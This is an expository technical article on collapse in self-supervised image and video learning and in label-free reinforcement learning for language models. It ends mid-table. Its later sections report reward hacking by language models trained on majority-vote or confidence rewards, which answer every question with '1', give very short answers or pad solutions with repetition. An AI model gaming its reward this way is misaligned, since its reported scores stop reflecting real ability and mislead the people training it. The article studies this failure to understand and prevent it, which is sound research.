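Preventing complete collapse guarantees only that representations vary. They can still vary in too few dimensions, or reflect the wrong property of the input.

### Dimensional collapse and its two causes

In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021), Jing, Vincent and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet and computed the covariance matrix of its 128 outputs. The matrix's singular values measure how much the outputs vary in each of 128 perpendicular directions. According to Meta AI's account, about 30 of these values had dropped to zero. The outputs therefore didn't vary in those directions, although the negative pairs had kept different images apart.

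One cause is augmentation that alters the views too strongly. For a one-layer linear encoder W trained with a contrastive loss, Jing and colleagues derive

dW/dt = WX, where X = Σ₀ − Σ₁

Here Σ₀ measures how much images differ from each other, and Σ₁ measures how much two views of the same image differ. If Σ₀ is 1 and Σ₁ is 1.5 in some direction, and both stay fixed, the weights in that direction decay as e^(−0.5t). This decay may do little harm, since the direction carries more noise than signal.

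The other cause affects only networks with at least two layers, and it operates even when the augmentation is mild. The two layers gradually align, so that each singular value σ₁ of the first is paired with a singular value σ₂ of the second. If x is the strength of X in the corresponding direction, the pair follows

dσ₁/dt = xσ₁σ₂² and dσ₂/dt = xσ₂σ₁²

Small values therefore grow very slowly. Suppose x stays at 1 and both layers start at 0.5 in one direction and 0.1 in another. By time 1.9, the product σ₁σ₂ grows from 0.25 to 5 in the first direction, but only from 0.01 to 0.0104 in the second. The data favour neither direction, so the difference comes entirely from the starting weights.

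Counting non-zero singular values is a poor way to measure this, because a collapsed direction usually keeps a tiny variance. Effective rank avoids the problem. It divides each singular value by their sum, giving shares pₖ that add up to 1, and then computes

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. The values 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give only 2.2, although all four are above zero. *IConE* (2026) notes that effective rank ranges from 1 to the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of dimensions.

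### The watermark example

Effective rank measures how evenly representations spread out, but not what makes them differ. For example, suppose the scalar model has a second input feature, so that each photograph contains an object and a watermark, each described by one number. The two numbers are independent and have variance 1. The object's correlation between views is 0.9 because crops cut off parts of it. The watermark survives every crop intact, so its correlation is 1.

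The encoder has a single output, a × object + b × watermark. With VICReg's usual weights, the loss is

5a² + 50 max(0, 1 − √(a² + b²))

| Encoder | Invariance cost | Variance cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Object only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Equal mixture | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Watermark only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The variance term rules out the constant encoder but does not distinguish between the other three. The invariance term then selects the watermark. Gradient descent makes b/a grow exponentially, so an encoder that starts with any trace of the watermark ends up encoding only the watermark.

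Training with a predictor and a stop-gradient also favors the watermark over the object. With p fixed at 0.95, the ratio of drive to decay is 0.95 for the object and 1.05 for the watermark, so the representation of the object shrinks while that of the watermark grows.

Adding a second output does not necessarily help. Using both outputs for the watermark incurs a covariance penalty of 2, while using one for the watermark and one for the object incurs a penalty of 5. If the object's correlation were 0.97, the penalty for encoding it would fall to 1.5, making it the lower of the two.

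### World models that encode the background

In video, successive frames can serve as the views. Sobal and colleagues (2022) used them in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* to train JEPAs as world models, which predict how a scene changes in response to actions. Each video showed a dot moving around a square in 17 frames of 28 × 28 pixels. The encoder turned each frame into 512 numbers, and the predictor used these and the dot's known movements to predict the representations of later frames. They adapted the loss from either VICReg or SimCLR.

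The researchers placed random noise or a photograph behind the dot. The background changed with every frame in some datasets, while in others it stayed fixed during a video but differed between videos. They trained the network on a million videos, then froze it and trained a linear layer to read off the dot's position.

Every method located the dot well when the background changed, but both JEPAs failed when it stayed fixed, even though the researchers had tuned each method separately for every type and brightness of noise. A model trained to reconstruct the frames still worked with noise up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

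Another experiment used three dots in separate colour channels and no background. One moved according to known actions, one moved unpredictably, and one stayed still during each video. The table gives the root-mean-square error in each dot's position, in a square with sides of length 1.

| Method | Controlled dot | Unpredictable dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
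| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The VICReg model located the stationary dot but did worse than an untrained network on the controlled dot. Inverse dynamics, which trains the encoder by predicting the action from two successive representations, had the opposite result.

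Sobal and colleagues explain the failure with an encoder that copies 512 noise values from a fixed background. These values stay constant during a video, so a predictor that returns its input unchanged makes no errors. They also vary between videos and are independent of each other, so the variance and covariance terms are zero too. *H-JEPA* (2026) objects that this shows only that a useless encoder can reach zero loss, and argues that, under more general conditions, the objective prefers such an encoder. In the dot experiment, the dot's movements are predictable too, so encoding the dot need not raise the loss. But the dot has only two coordinates, while the noise has hundreds of independent values that can fill the 512 outputs.

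The problem that Sobal and colleagues found in what they called a toy dataset persists in newer models. In *MotionJEPA* (2026), Karmann, Li and colleagues tested LeWorldModel, a JEPA that relies on SIGReg, on a synthetic version of Pong. They measured how well another network could recover each part of the game from the representations, where an error of 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average. The error was 0.003 for the slowly changing score and 0.999 for the ball. An untrained encoder had an error of 0.143 for the ball, so training had removed information that random weights preserved. A shortage of dimensions cannot be the reason, because the representation had 192 and the game had only six state variables. Tuning LeWorldModel reduced the ball's error to 0.163 in Pong, but the error was still 0.909 in a golf game.

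*Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) reports that fixed noise also stopped LeWorldModel from learning any dynamics in a robot-manipulation dataset. The SIGReg regularizer may offer little protection against this. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) argues that backgrounds that differ between recordings already produce the spread SIGReg requires, which reduces the pressure to encode the objects the robot moves.

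Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) prove in *Predictive Closure* that an ideally trained JEPA selects features as a set, not by the slowness of each feature alone. Among the sets that fit the regularizer, it encodes the one whose current values carry the most information about its own next values. It may therefore encode a traffic light that changes at random, because the light helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride. In their experiments, an unpredictable feature became easier to recover as it became more useful for predicting other features.

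A fixed watermark is perfectly predictable from one frame to the next. Levy and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by the Enigma Team that a small pattern took up most of the representation when it stayed fixed within each sequence, but that the model ignored the pattern when it changed with every frame.

### Shortcuts in image pretraining

Image researchers encountered unwanted solutions like these before joint-embedding methods became popular. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network to predict which of eight positions one patch of a photograph occupied relative to another. They expected this to require recognizing objects and their parts. To block easier cues, such as lines that continue from one patch into the next, they left a gap between the patches and randomly shifted each by up to 7 pixels.

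The network that Doersch and colleagues trained learned to use a cue they had not anticipated. Camera lenses focus different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras this shrinks the green channel towards the centre of the image. The separation between green and magenta then indicates where on the lens a patch came from. The researchers became suspicious when the network matched some patches with others from the same position in different photographs, regardless of content.

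To confirm the explanation, the researchers trained a network to predict a patch's absolute position. On the 10 percent of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing colour differences along the green–magenta axis raised the error to 0.321, which weakened the cue considerably without eliminating it. Replacing two of the three colour channels with noise worked about as well.

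Joint-embedding methods have a similar problem with colour. Crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) showed in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, which introduced SimCLR, that colour histograms are enough to tell photographs apart. They conjecture that networks trained only on crops use colour as a shortcut to match them. With any single type of alteration, their network could match views of the same photograph almost perfectly but learned poor representations.

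Distorting the colours of the crops makes the histograms less useful. Raising the distortion from one eighth of the standard strength to full strength increased accuracy from 59.6 to 63.2 percent. Distortion does not replace cropping, though. In a separate comparison, which *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites, accuracy was 56.3 percent with both and 18.8 percent with colour distortion alone.

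In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved that, under idealized assumptions, an encoder can reach the minimum contrastive loss whether it registers or ignores any given feature. Better optimization of the loss therefore would not ensure that an encoder learns a particular feature. They also trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. Making the negative pairs harder to distinguish improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour.

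### The same loss with different results

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, argue that a low contrastive loss guarantees nothing about later tasks without assumptions about the architecture and training algorithm. In their simplest example, each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the correct label depends only on the first few. The augmentation keeps those few and multiplies all the others by a random number between 0 and 1. This seems sensible because it changes only the numbers that don't affect the label.

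| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be useful | 4.939 | 100 |
| Constructed to be useless | 4.939 | 50 |
| Trained neural network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Trained neural network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Trained linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5 |

The two constructed encoders have the same loss, but one classifies perfectly and the other performs at chance. Among the trained encoders, the one with the highest loss is the most accurate. Shrinking the irrelevant numbers doesn't change their signs, so a nonlinear network can still recover the signs and use them to match views. A linear encoder can't extract signs, so it has to rely more on the numbers that stay fixed.

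A contrastive loss rewards keeping inputs apart, regardless of which inputs end up as neighbours. Suppose an encoder places two cats at −2 and −1 on a line and two dogs at 1 and 2. Swapping the second cat with the first dog leaves the four positions and the loss unchanged, but the order is now cat, dog, cat, dog, so no threshold separates the classes. Saunshi and colleagues use this property to prove that for every encoder there is another with the same or lower loss and near-chance accuracy, provided that no two inputs can produce the same view and that the representation has few dimensions relative to the number of inputs.

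Swapping would be harder if a crop of one cat could be identical to a crop of the other, because the encoder would have to represent both the same way. Earlier theories assumed that views of the same class overlap in this way. Saunshi and colleagues tested the assumption by training a network to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of the same class a view came from. The network was right more than 99.5 percent of the time, so ordinary views hardly overlap. Contrastive learning still works on them, so the loss alone can't explain its success.

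They also added a few pseudorandom pixels to each image that identified it in all its views. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer reached a much lower contrastive loss than a ResNet-18 but classified images at close to chance. The ResNet-18 ignored the pixels and continued to classify well. In experiments on news articles, a simple encoder that ignores word order reached about 90 percent accuracy, while a transformer could reach a low loss and still classify poorly.

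Later theory supports the view that the architecture matters. In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, HaoChen and Ma (2022) show that a network of limited capacity recovers the groupings in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that when the training pairs are not diverse enough, no amount of data lets contrastive learning recover the underlying structure unless the architecture constrains the solution.

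### Scoring representations by their rank

Testing whether a representation is useful normally requires labels, which self-supervised learning is meant to avoid. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed using effective rank instead. They trained 110 models with five joint-embedding methods and evaluated them on 11 datasets. Among models trained with the same method, higher rank generally went with higher accuracy. Choosing training settings by rank alone gave ImageNet accuracy that was, on average, less than half a percentage point lower than choosing them by labels.

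A linear classifier can't separate many classes if its inputs occupy too few dimensions, so low rank limits accuracy. High rank removes this limit but doesn't guarantee that the dimensions hold useful information. Garrido and colleagues mention "degenerate solutions at full-rank" as exceptions to the correlation they found between rank and performance. With VICReg, the best run on a dataset of car photographs did not have the highest rank. In another experiment, they had to cap the accepted ranks because the highest values were unrealistic.

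They also advise against comparing different methods by rank. *IdEst* (2026) adds that different architectures aren't comparable either, because the number of outputs limits the score. For example, the largest DINOv3 model and a much smaller one have similar ImageNet accuracy but very different ranks. Training settings can shift the score too. In *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank* (2024), one layer of a speech model had an effective rank of 441 or 608, depending on the number of target clusters and the amount of masking. Rank still correlated with performance overall.

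Garrido and colleagues used rank only to choose between finished runs, but some joint-embedding losses also push rank up during training. *Matrix Information Theory for Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) shows that effective rank increases as the covariance matrix approaches equal variance in every direction. VICReg's variance and covariance terms are designed to produce this equal variance, and so is SIGReg.

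Once training maximizes rank, a high rank is no longer good evidence of a representation's quality. Sobal and colleagues' encoder, which copies 512 independent noise values, would have an effective rank close to 512, the highest possible. Barlow Twins learned nothing useful from its decorrelation terms alone.

A high score would be harder to get with random outputs if the score also used the views. LiDAR, which *IConE* describes, compares how much representations vary between images with how much they vary between views of the same image. But each image's watermark is different and stays the same in all of its views, so an encoder that copied several independent watermarks would score very well.

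### The designer's intent is in the views

Changing the views can fix the watermark example without changing the loss function. If each view gets a fresh random watermark, the watermark's correlation between views falls from 1 to 0. Encoding it with unit variance now adds 50 to the loss, compared with 5 for the object, so the encoder learns the object. Sobal and colleagues' changing backgrounds worked the same way.

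Chen and colleagues found that stronger colour distortion improved SimCLR but lowered a label-trained network's accuracy from 77.0 to 75.7 percent. Labels already define what the second network should learn, so distorting its inputs mostly removes useful information. In joint-embedding training, the designer defines what the network should learn mainly by choosing what the two views share, and these results suggest how much depends on that choice.

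No choice of views suits every purpose. The score in Pong is a distraction for an agent trying to hit the ball, but essential for working out who is winning. In Karmann and colleagues' experiments, an inverse-dynamics model encoded the bats, which the actions control, but not the ball or the score. Their method, MotionJEPA, encoded all three by also predicting a representation of the difference between successive frames. This extra term builds in the assumption that anything that moves is worth encoding.

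Designers can only randomize a distraction they have recognized. Doersch and colleagues had planned for lines that continued across patches, but they learned about the lens's chromatic aberration from the network's behaviour.

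## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Reinforcement learning has made language models much better at mathematics and programming. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. This requires a correct answer for every training problem, which is expensive to obtain, particularly for problems that few people can solve. Label-free reinforcement learning instead computes rewards from the model's own outputs, most often by treating its most common answer as correct.

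For example, suppose the model is asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. It writes 32 solutions, of which 15 end in 8, 10 end in 9 and the rest in other numbers. The most common answer, 8, becomes the label, and in this case it is correct. The 15 solutions that reach it receive a reward of 1, the others receive 0, and a training step makes the rewarded solutions more likely. If 9 had been the most common answer, the same procedure would have made 9 more likely.

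A model's average reward is therefore the share of its answers that match the majority answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The table compares four imaginary models that write many solutions to each question.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right 70 percent of the time on every question | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 |
| Always gives the same wrong answer to a question, but different answers to different questions | 1 | 0 |
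| Answers 1 to every question | 1 | Close to 0 |

The last model has collapsed completely, yet it scores better than a useful but imperfect model such as the one in the first row, just as a constant encoder does. The label is fixed within a training step, as if behind a stop-gradient, but the model's next batch of answers produces new labels.

Such models also occur in practice. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a collapsed model's most likely answer was the same letter for all 64 multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy was 12 percent.

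### Early gains and a template answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used the majority reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model for mathematics. They trained separate copies on three sets of problems and tested them on competition problems from outside those sets. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as in comparison runs that used the correct answers. With two of the training sets, it also reached about the same peak. With all three, peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's.

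The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,400 difficult problems. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell, while the run trained with correct answers kept improving. As accuracy fell, both the reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of the model's outputs have changed.

After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with a few incoherent tokens followed by the number 1. Before training, it began a question about perfect squares by working out that 44 is the largest number whose square is below 2023. After training, its whole response to the same question was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

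Collapse took longer on MATH, an easier training set, appearing only after more than two passes through the data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues argue that this is to be expected, because giving the same response to every question maximizes the reward. But giving each question its own fixed answer would also maximize the reward while preserving much more of the model's ability, so the optimality of collapse doesn't explain why training ends there.

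### Why wrong labels can still help

The early gains are also puzzling, because a majority vote adds no outside information about which answers are correct. The majority answers themselves improve, which would not happen if training only made each question's most common answer more common. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a case in which label-free training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on a standard test from 66.4 to 85.2 percent.

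They trace these gains to how updates from different problems add up. A training step sums the gradients from a batch of problems and applies the total to weights that all problems share. In the models they measured, with batches of 64 to 128, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem. Wrong labels do real harm only if the errors from many of them point in the same direction.

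Suppose 100 wrong labels each add an error of length 1 to the update. The total error has a length of 100 if they all point the same way, but only about 10 if they point in unrelated directions, because they mostly cancel. The gradients from correct labels share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh errors that point in unrelated directions.

Wilson and colleagues compared majority-vote and correct-label updates on five models. The majority-vote update matched the correct-label update about as closely as two correct-label updates from different problems matched each other. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but they estimated that the batch's combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them. Randomly flipping up to 30 percent of the correct rewards also left the update's direction intact, but flipping the same share by a rule based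 on response length changed it.

This agreement holds for individual updates but not for whole training runs, since the run with correct labels ended with more accurate majority answers. The cancellation also does not protect against an error that many problems share, such as a preference for answering 1.

### What happens to a single question

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that the majority reward sharpens a model's existing preferences. Suppose training includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the previous version of the model. If the label stays fixed, the best response to the reward is to multiply the probability of every solution that reaches the majority answer by e^(1/β), and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A majority answer with probability q therefore moves to

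q′ = q e^(1/β) / (q e^(1/β) + 1 − q)

For β = 1, the probability of a majority answer would rise from 0.40 to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Actual training covers only part of this distance at each step. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every step makes some progress. Under these assumptions, the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1, whether or not the answer is correct.

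He and colleagues checked these assumptions by training on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 solutions per step. None of the majority answers changed, and their shares of the votes rose from between 7 and 15 percent to more than 98 percent after 50 steps. In another experiment, they trained on each of 25 problems separately with a reward for confidence. The model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them.

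Sharpening hurts most on difficult problems, because their majority answers are more often wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which a popular wrong answer becomes the label, the update makes that answer more likely, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

The assumption of a stable majority is weakest when two answers start nearly tied. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) simulated a question with two close leaders among ten options, using eight samples per step. The answer that started second won 30 percent of the runs. Random variation in the first few votes decided the winner, and the reward then widened its lead. In a simplified model with separate parameters for each answer, the chance that the second answer wins is the probability that normally distributed noise exceeds the initial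 gap.

In a real network, an update to one answer also affects the others, so making a less popular answer less likely can make one of the leading answers less likely too. Hwang and colleagues measured these effects in three language models before training and used them to predict which answer each question would settle on. Their predictions were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. They also continued training on 1,792 questions that had already settled, and no other answer overtook the settled one on any of them.

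Sharpening alone would be a fairly mild failure. If every question kept its initial majority answer, final accuracy would equal that of the original model's majority vote, which is usually better than a single attempt. Sharpening alone could not make a model answer 1 to every question.

### Different rewards fail in different ways

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with the majority reward and four certainty-based rewards, which measure the model's confidence in a solution from the probabilities it assigns to tokens (words or parts of words). They tuned each method separately. Performance typically rose and then fell, but the methods failed in different ways.

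| Reward | What earns a high score | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetition |

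The answers are short because the formula multiplies token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for a 10-token answer but 0.00003 for a 100-token answer. The two entropy rewards average over tokens, so short answers lose this advantage. But repeated text is easy to predict, so padding a solution with it raises the average reward.

The most stable settings that He and colleagues found for the majority reward delayed collapse until about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data, but did not prevent it. Runs with 32 solutions per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with 8 or fewer remained stable for a full pass.

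### The collapse step

The starting model strongly affected how long training remained useful. With the majority reward, Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within about 200. A related Qwen model of the same size, which had already been trained on worked solutions, did not collapse during the run.

He and colleagues turn this into a test of the starting model. They define reward accuracy as the share of label-free rewards that match the rewards based on the correct answers. When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, every solution gets a reward of 1 when it should get 0, so reward accuracy is zero. The collapse step is the point at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent.

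With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models collapsed at steps ranging from 14 to 195. Models that lasted longer generally gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. Finding the collapse steps took less than a fifth of the tokens needed to train all seven models that way. He et al. also say that the test needs no correct answers, but it relies on reward accuracy, which by their own definition can't be computed without them.

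### More problems make collapse more likely

Reward hacking also depended on the size of the training set. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Runs with 128 problems or fewer remained stable, while those with 512 or more showed reward hacking. Across three random seeds, training on 32 problems never led to collapse and training on 512 always did.

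The small runs remained stable even when most labels were wrong. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model settle on the wrong answers to those problems, but its scores on two separate competition tests still improved.

Every run had the same number of steps, so additional training does not explain why the models trained on larger sets collapsed. In 600 steps, a model trains on each of 32 problems 600 times, each of 512 problems about 38 times, or each of 16,384 problems about once. The repetition seems to have protected against collapse, even though larger training sets normally protect against overfitting.

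Shafayat et al. saw no fall in accuracy when they trained on just the 30 problems from one competition. They conjecture that the model soon agrees with itself on so few problems and then has nothing more to learn from the reward. He et al. suggest that small sets change the model only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Both explanations are plausible, but neither gives a critical number of problems or explains how the model comes to give the same answer to all of them.

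### A race between sharpening and a shared bias

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains both with a model of N problems that share a parameter. Each problem has two possible answers, + and −. The model answers + with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so it is undecided at z = 0 and becomes more confident as z moves away from 0 in either direction. It samples three answers to each problem and is rewarded for those that match the majority.

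In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, three + answers move z up by 1 − q and three − answers move it down by q, apart from a learning rate. The effects of two-to-one votes cancel on average. The average update is therefore

F(z) = q³(1 − q) − (1 − q)³q = q(1 − q)(2q − 1)

F is positive when + is the model's more likely answer and negative when − is, so the model's answers to each problem drift towards the current majority answer, an effect called sharpening. The drift is strongest at z = 1.317, where q is 0.79 and F is 0.096, and it fades as the model becomes certain.

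Now suppose z for problem i is uᵢ + λv. The number uᵢ affects only that problem, whereas v affects all of them and might represent a general preference for one answer. The coupling λ sets the strength of this shared influence. A step on one problem changes its own u and the shared v, so each u receives only 1/N of the updates and v receives them all. Leaving out the learning rate, the average change in z is

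dzᵢ/dt = F(zᵢ)/N + λ²⟨F⟩

where ⟨F⟩ is the average of F over all the problems. The coupling is squared because it scales both the effect of each problem on v and the effect of v on each problem.

At the start, half the problems lean towards + with z = a and half lean towards − with z = −a. Their effects on v cancel, so the average ⟨F⟩ is zero. But sampling noise will soon shift all the problems slightly in one direction, by an amount b. Since F(−z) = −F(z), the average becomes

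⟨F⟩ = ½[F(a + b) − F(a − b)] ≈ F′(a)b

where F′ is the slope of F. To leading order, the confidence a and the shared bias b then change at the rates

da/dt = F(a)/N and db/dt = λ²F′(a)b

F rises until z = 1.317, so the bias grows while a is below that value and shrinks afterwards. The bias's growth rate does not depend on N, but a takes time proportional to N to reach 1.317. With more problems, each one stays undecided longer and the bias has more time to grow.

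Dividing the second rate by the first removes time from the calculation:

d(ln b)/da = λ²N F′(a)/F(a)

Integrating from the initial confidence a₀ to 1.317 shows that the bias grows by a factor of (0.096/F(a₀))^(λ²N). If it starts at a noise level δ, it has to reach roughly 1 to flip the problems that prefer the other answer. This gives the critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(0.096/F(a₀)))

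Take a coupling of 0.3, noise of 0.01 and an initial confidence of 0.5. The model then starts by giving its preferred answer 62 percent of the time, and F(0.5) is 0.058. Without rounding, the logarithm in the denominator is 0.514, so

N_c ≈ 4.61 / (0.09 × 0.514) ≈ 100

The table shows how quickly the outcome changes with the number of problems.

| Problems | Growth of the bias | Predicted bias at z = 1.317 |
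|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 times | 0.03 |
| 50 | 10 times | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 times | 1 |
| 200 | 10,000 times | Far above 1, so the problems collapse first |

The critical size of 100 is approximate because the minority can flip before the bias reaches 1. For the same values, Ding's numerical solution of the equations without further noise implies a critical size of about 78. The threshold measured in simulations, where sampling adds noise throughout training, implies about 57.

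The shared bias is the kind of error that does not cancel in Wilson and colleagues' analysis. Random preferences on individual problems pull in different directions, but once the model slightly prefers one answer, the undecided problems all reinforce that preference.

### How well the theory predicts collapse

Ding's simulations had the predicted sharp transition. With a coupling of 0.1 and an initial confidence of 0.5, the critical size was about 536 problems. Above it, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 percent, which is what random guessing between two answers would give. Increasing the batch size from 8 to 128 raised the critical size only from 355 to 765. When all the problems started with a confidence above 1.317, no answers flipped, even with 16,384 problems.

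Experiments on language models are consistent with confidence playing a role in collapse. He et al. found that models that were less certain at the start collapsed sooner. When Shafayat et al. trained on the third of the DAPO dataset where the original model's votes agreed most, they saw no collapse in three passes through the data.

The findings on the number of samples per problem are harder to reconcile. In Ding's simulations, raising this number from 3 to 16 almost tripled the critical size and so made collapse less likely. He and colleagues found that language models collapsed sooner with 16 or 32 samples than with 8. They measured the time to collapse rather than the critical number of problems, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the theory doesn't explain the difference.

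Ding also trained small transformers to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. An ordinary network became more likely to collapse as the number of training problems grew. In one set of runs, none of six collapsed with 16 problems and all six did with 512 or more. A second design forced the network to reverse its answer whenever the two halves of the input swapped places, so it could not favour one answer on every problem. None of its 168 runs collapsed. Adding a strong shared bias to this design led to collapse in 335 of 336 runs. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes the collapse, at least in small networks.

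Predicting which networks will collapse is harder. Ding measured the connections between problems before training and simulated what would follow. These forecasts ranked the risks well, but they were on the correct side of 50 percent in only 71 percent of cases. Always predicting collapse would have been right in 73 percent. For one confident network, the initial measurements implied that the shared bias would barely grow, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The connections can change during training, but this doesn't explain all the errors, because they changed little in the ordinary networks.

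Nobody has yet measured the coupling in a pretrained language model for this purpose. Ding's theory can accommodate the threshold that He and colleagues found between 128 and 512 problems, but did not predict it.

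## Applying the same remedies to self-rewarded language models

Training on majority votes already has the equivalent of a stop-gradient, one of the remedies for collapse, because no gradient passes through the vote that produces the label. Training still collapses, as the scalar model does when it has a stop-gradient but no predictor.

We can calculate how close this parallel is for a single question with two possible answers. As before, let the model answer + with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two independent answers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which has slope 2q(1 − q)(2q − 1) in z. Each answer contributes half of that slope, so treating the second as a fixed label leaves q(1 − q)(2q − 1). This is exactly the average update F that Ding derives for a vote among three answers. At q = 0.7, the full slope is 0.168 and the update is 0.084. The stop-gradient halves the speed and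 keeps the direction, just as it changes 0.2w to 0.1w in the scalar model.

In a three-answer vote, the average reward is 1 − q(1 − q), and F is also its full slope. Ignoring the gradient through the vote therefore makes no difference on average for this reward.

The parallel holds only for a single question. A model can drift towards the same answer for every question only through weights that the questions share, and the scalar model has no such weights. Shrinking w to zero also always destroys information, whereas becoming certain of one answer does no harm if the answer is right. Majority voting has no counterpart to the predictor either. An answer has to equal the label exactly, which corresponds to fixing p at 1, where the scalar encoder shrinks.

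### Rewording the question

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted two further ideas from self-supervised image training. Their first method, Co-rewarding-I, creates a second view of each question by having a separate language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrite it with different wording and setting but the same answer. The model in training answers each version eight times. The majority answer to the original becomes the label for the answers to the rewritten version, and vice versa.

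A model that relies on a superficial detail will often answer the two versions differently and lose reward. But a model that answers 1 to everything still receives the full reward. Rewording doesn't remove a preference for one answer, just as cropping doesn't remove the watermark in the earlier example.

Zhang and colleagues trained on MATH (7,500 problems) and DAPO-14k (the English part of the DAPO set, about 14,100 problems). Ordinary majority voting collapsed on both, while Co-rewarding-I remained stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k. They suggest Co-rewarding-I did better on MATH because the rewordings there were more varied. In another language model's ratings, rewording increased sentence complexity by 9 percent on MATH and 4 percent on DAPO-14k. But the two sets also differ in size and difficulty, and Shafayat and colleagues had already found that even without rewording, collapse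 took longer on MATH.

It is also unclear how much the exchange of labels contributes to accuracy. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 89.8 percent on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, after training on the original MATH questions alone. Adding reworded questions raised the score to 93.5 percent when each version's labels came from that same version, and to 93.7 percent when the two versions exchanged labels, so most of the improvement came from adding the rewordings.

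The quality of the rewordings also matters. When the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B reworded the questions, it produced usable versions of only 2,060 of the 7,500, and GSM8K accuracy fell to 87.4 percent. The method doesn't need correct answers, but it needs a model capable of rewording questions without changing their answers, much as image researchers choose crops and colour changes that preserve content.

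### An averaged teacher

The second method, Co-rewarding-II, takes its labels from a momentum target, here called the teacher. The paper cites BYOL and DINO as precedents. For each question, the teacher writes eight solutions, and their majority answer becomes the label for the student's eight solutions. The averaging weight rises along a cosine curve from 0.99 to 0.9999, so each step moves the teacher 1 percent of the way toward the student at the start of training and 0.01 percent at the end.

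Co-rewarding-II did not collapse on either dataset. The table shows accuracy (in percent) for Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO-14k. MATH500 is a sample of test problems from MATH, and AIME24 consists of problems from a much harder competition.

| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.8 | 72.4 | 3.8 |
| Own majority answer | 91.7 | 78.6 | 11.3 |
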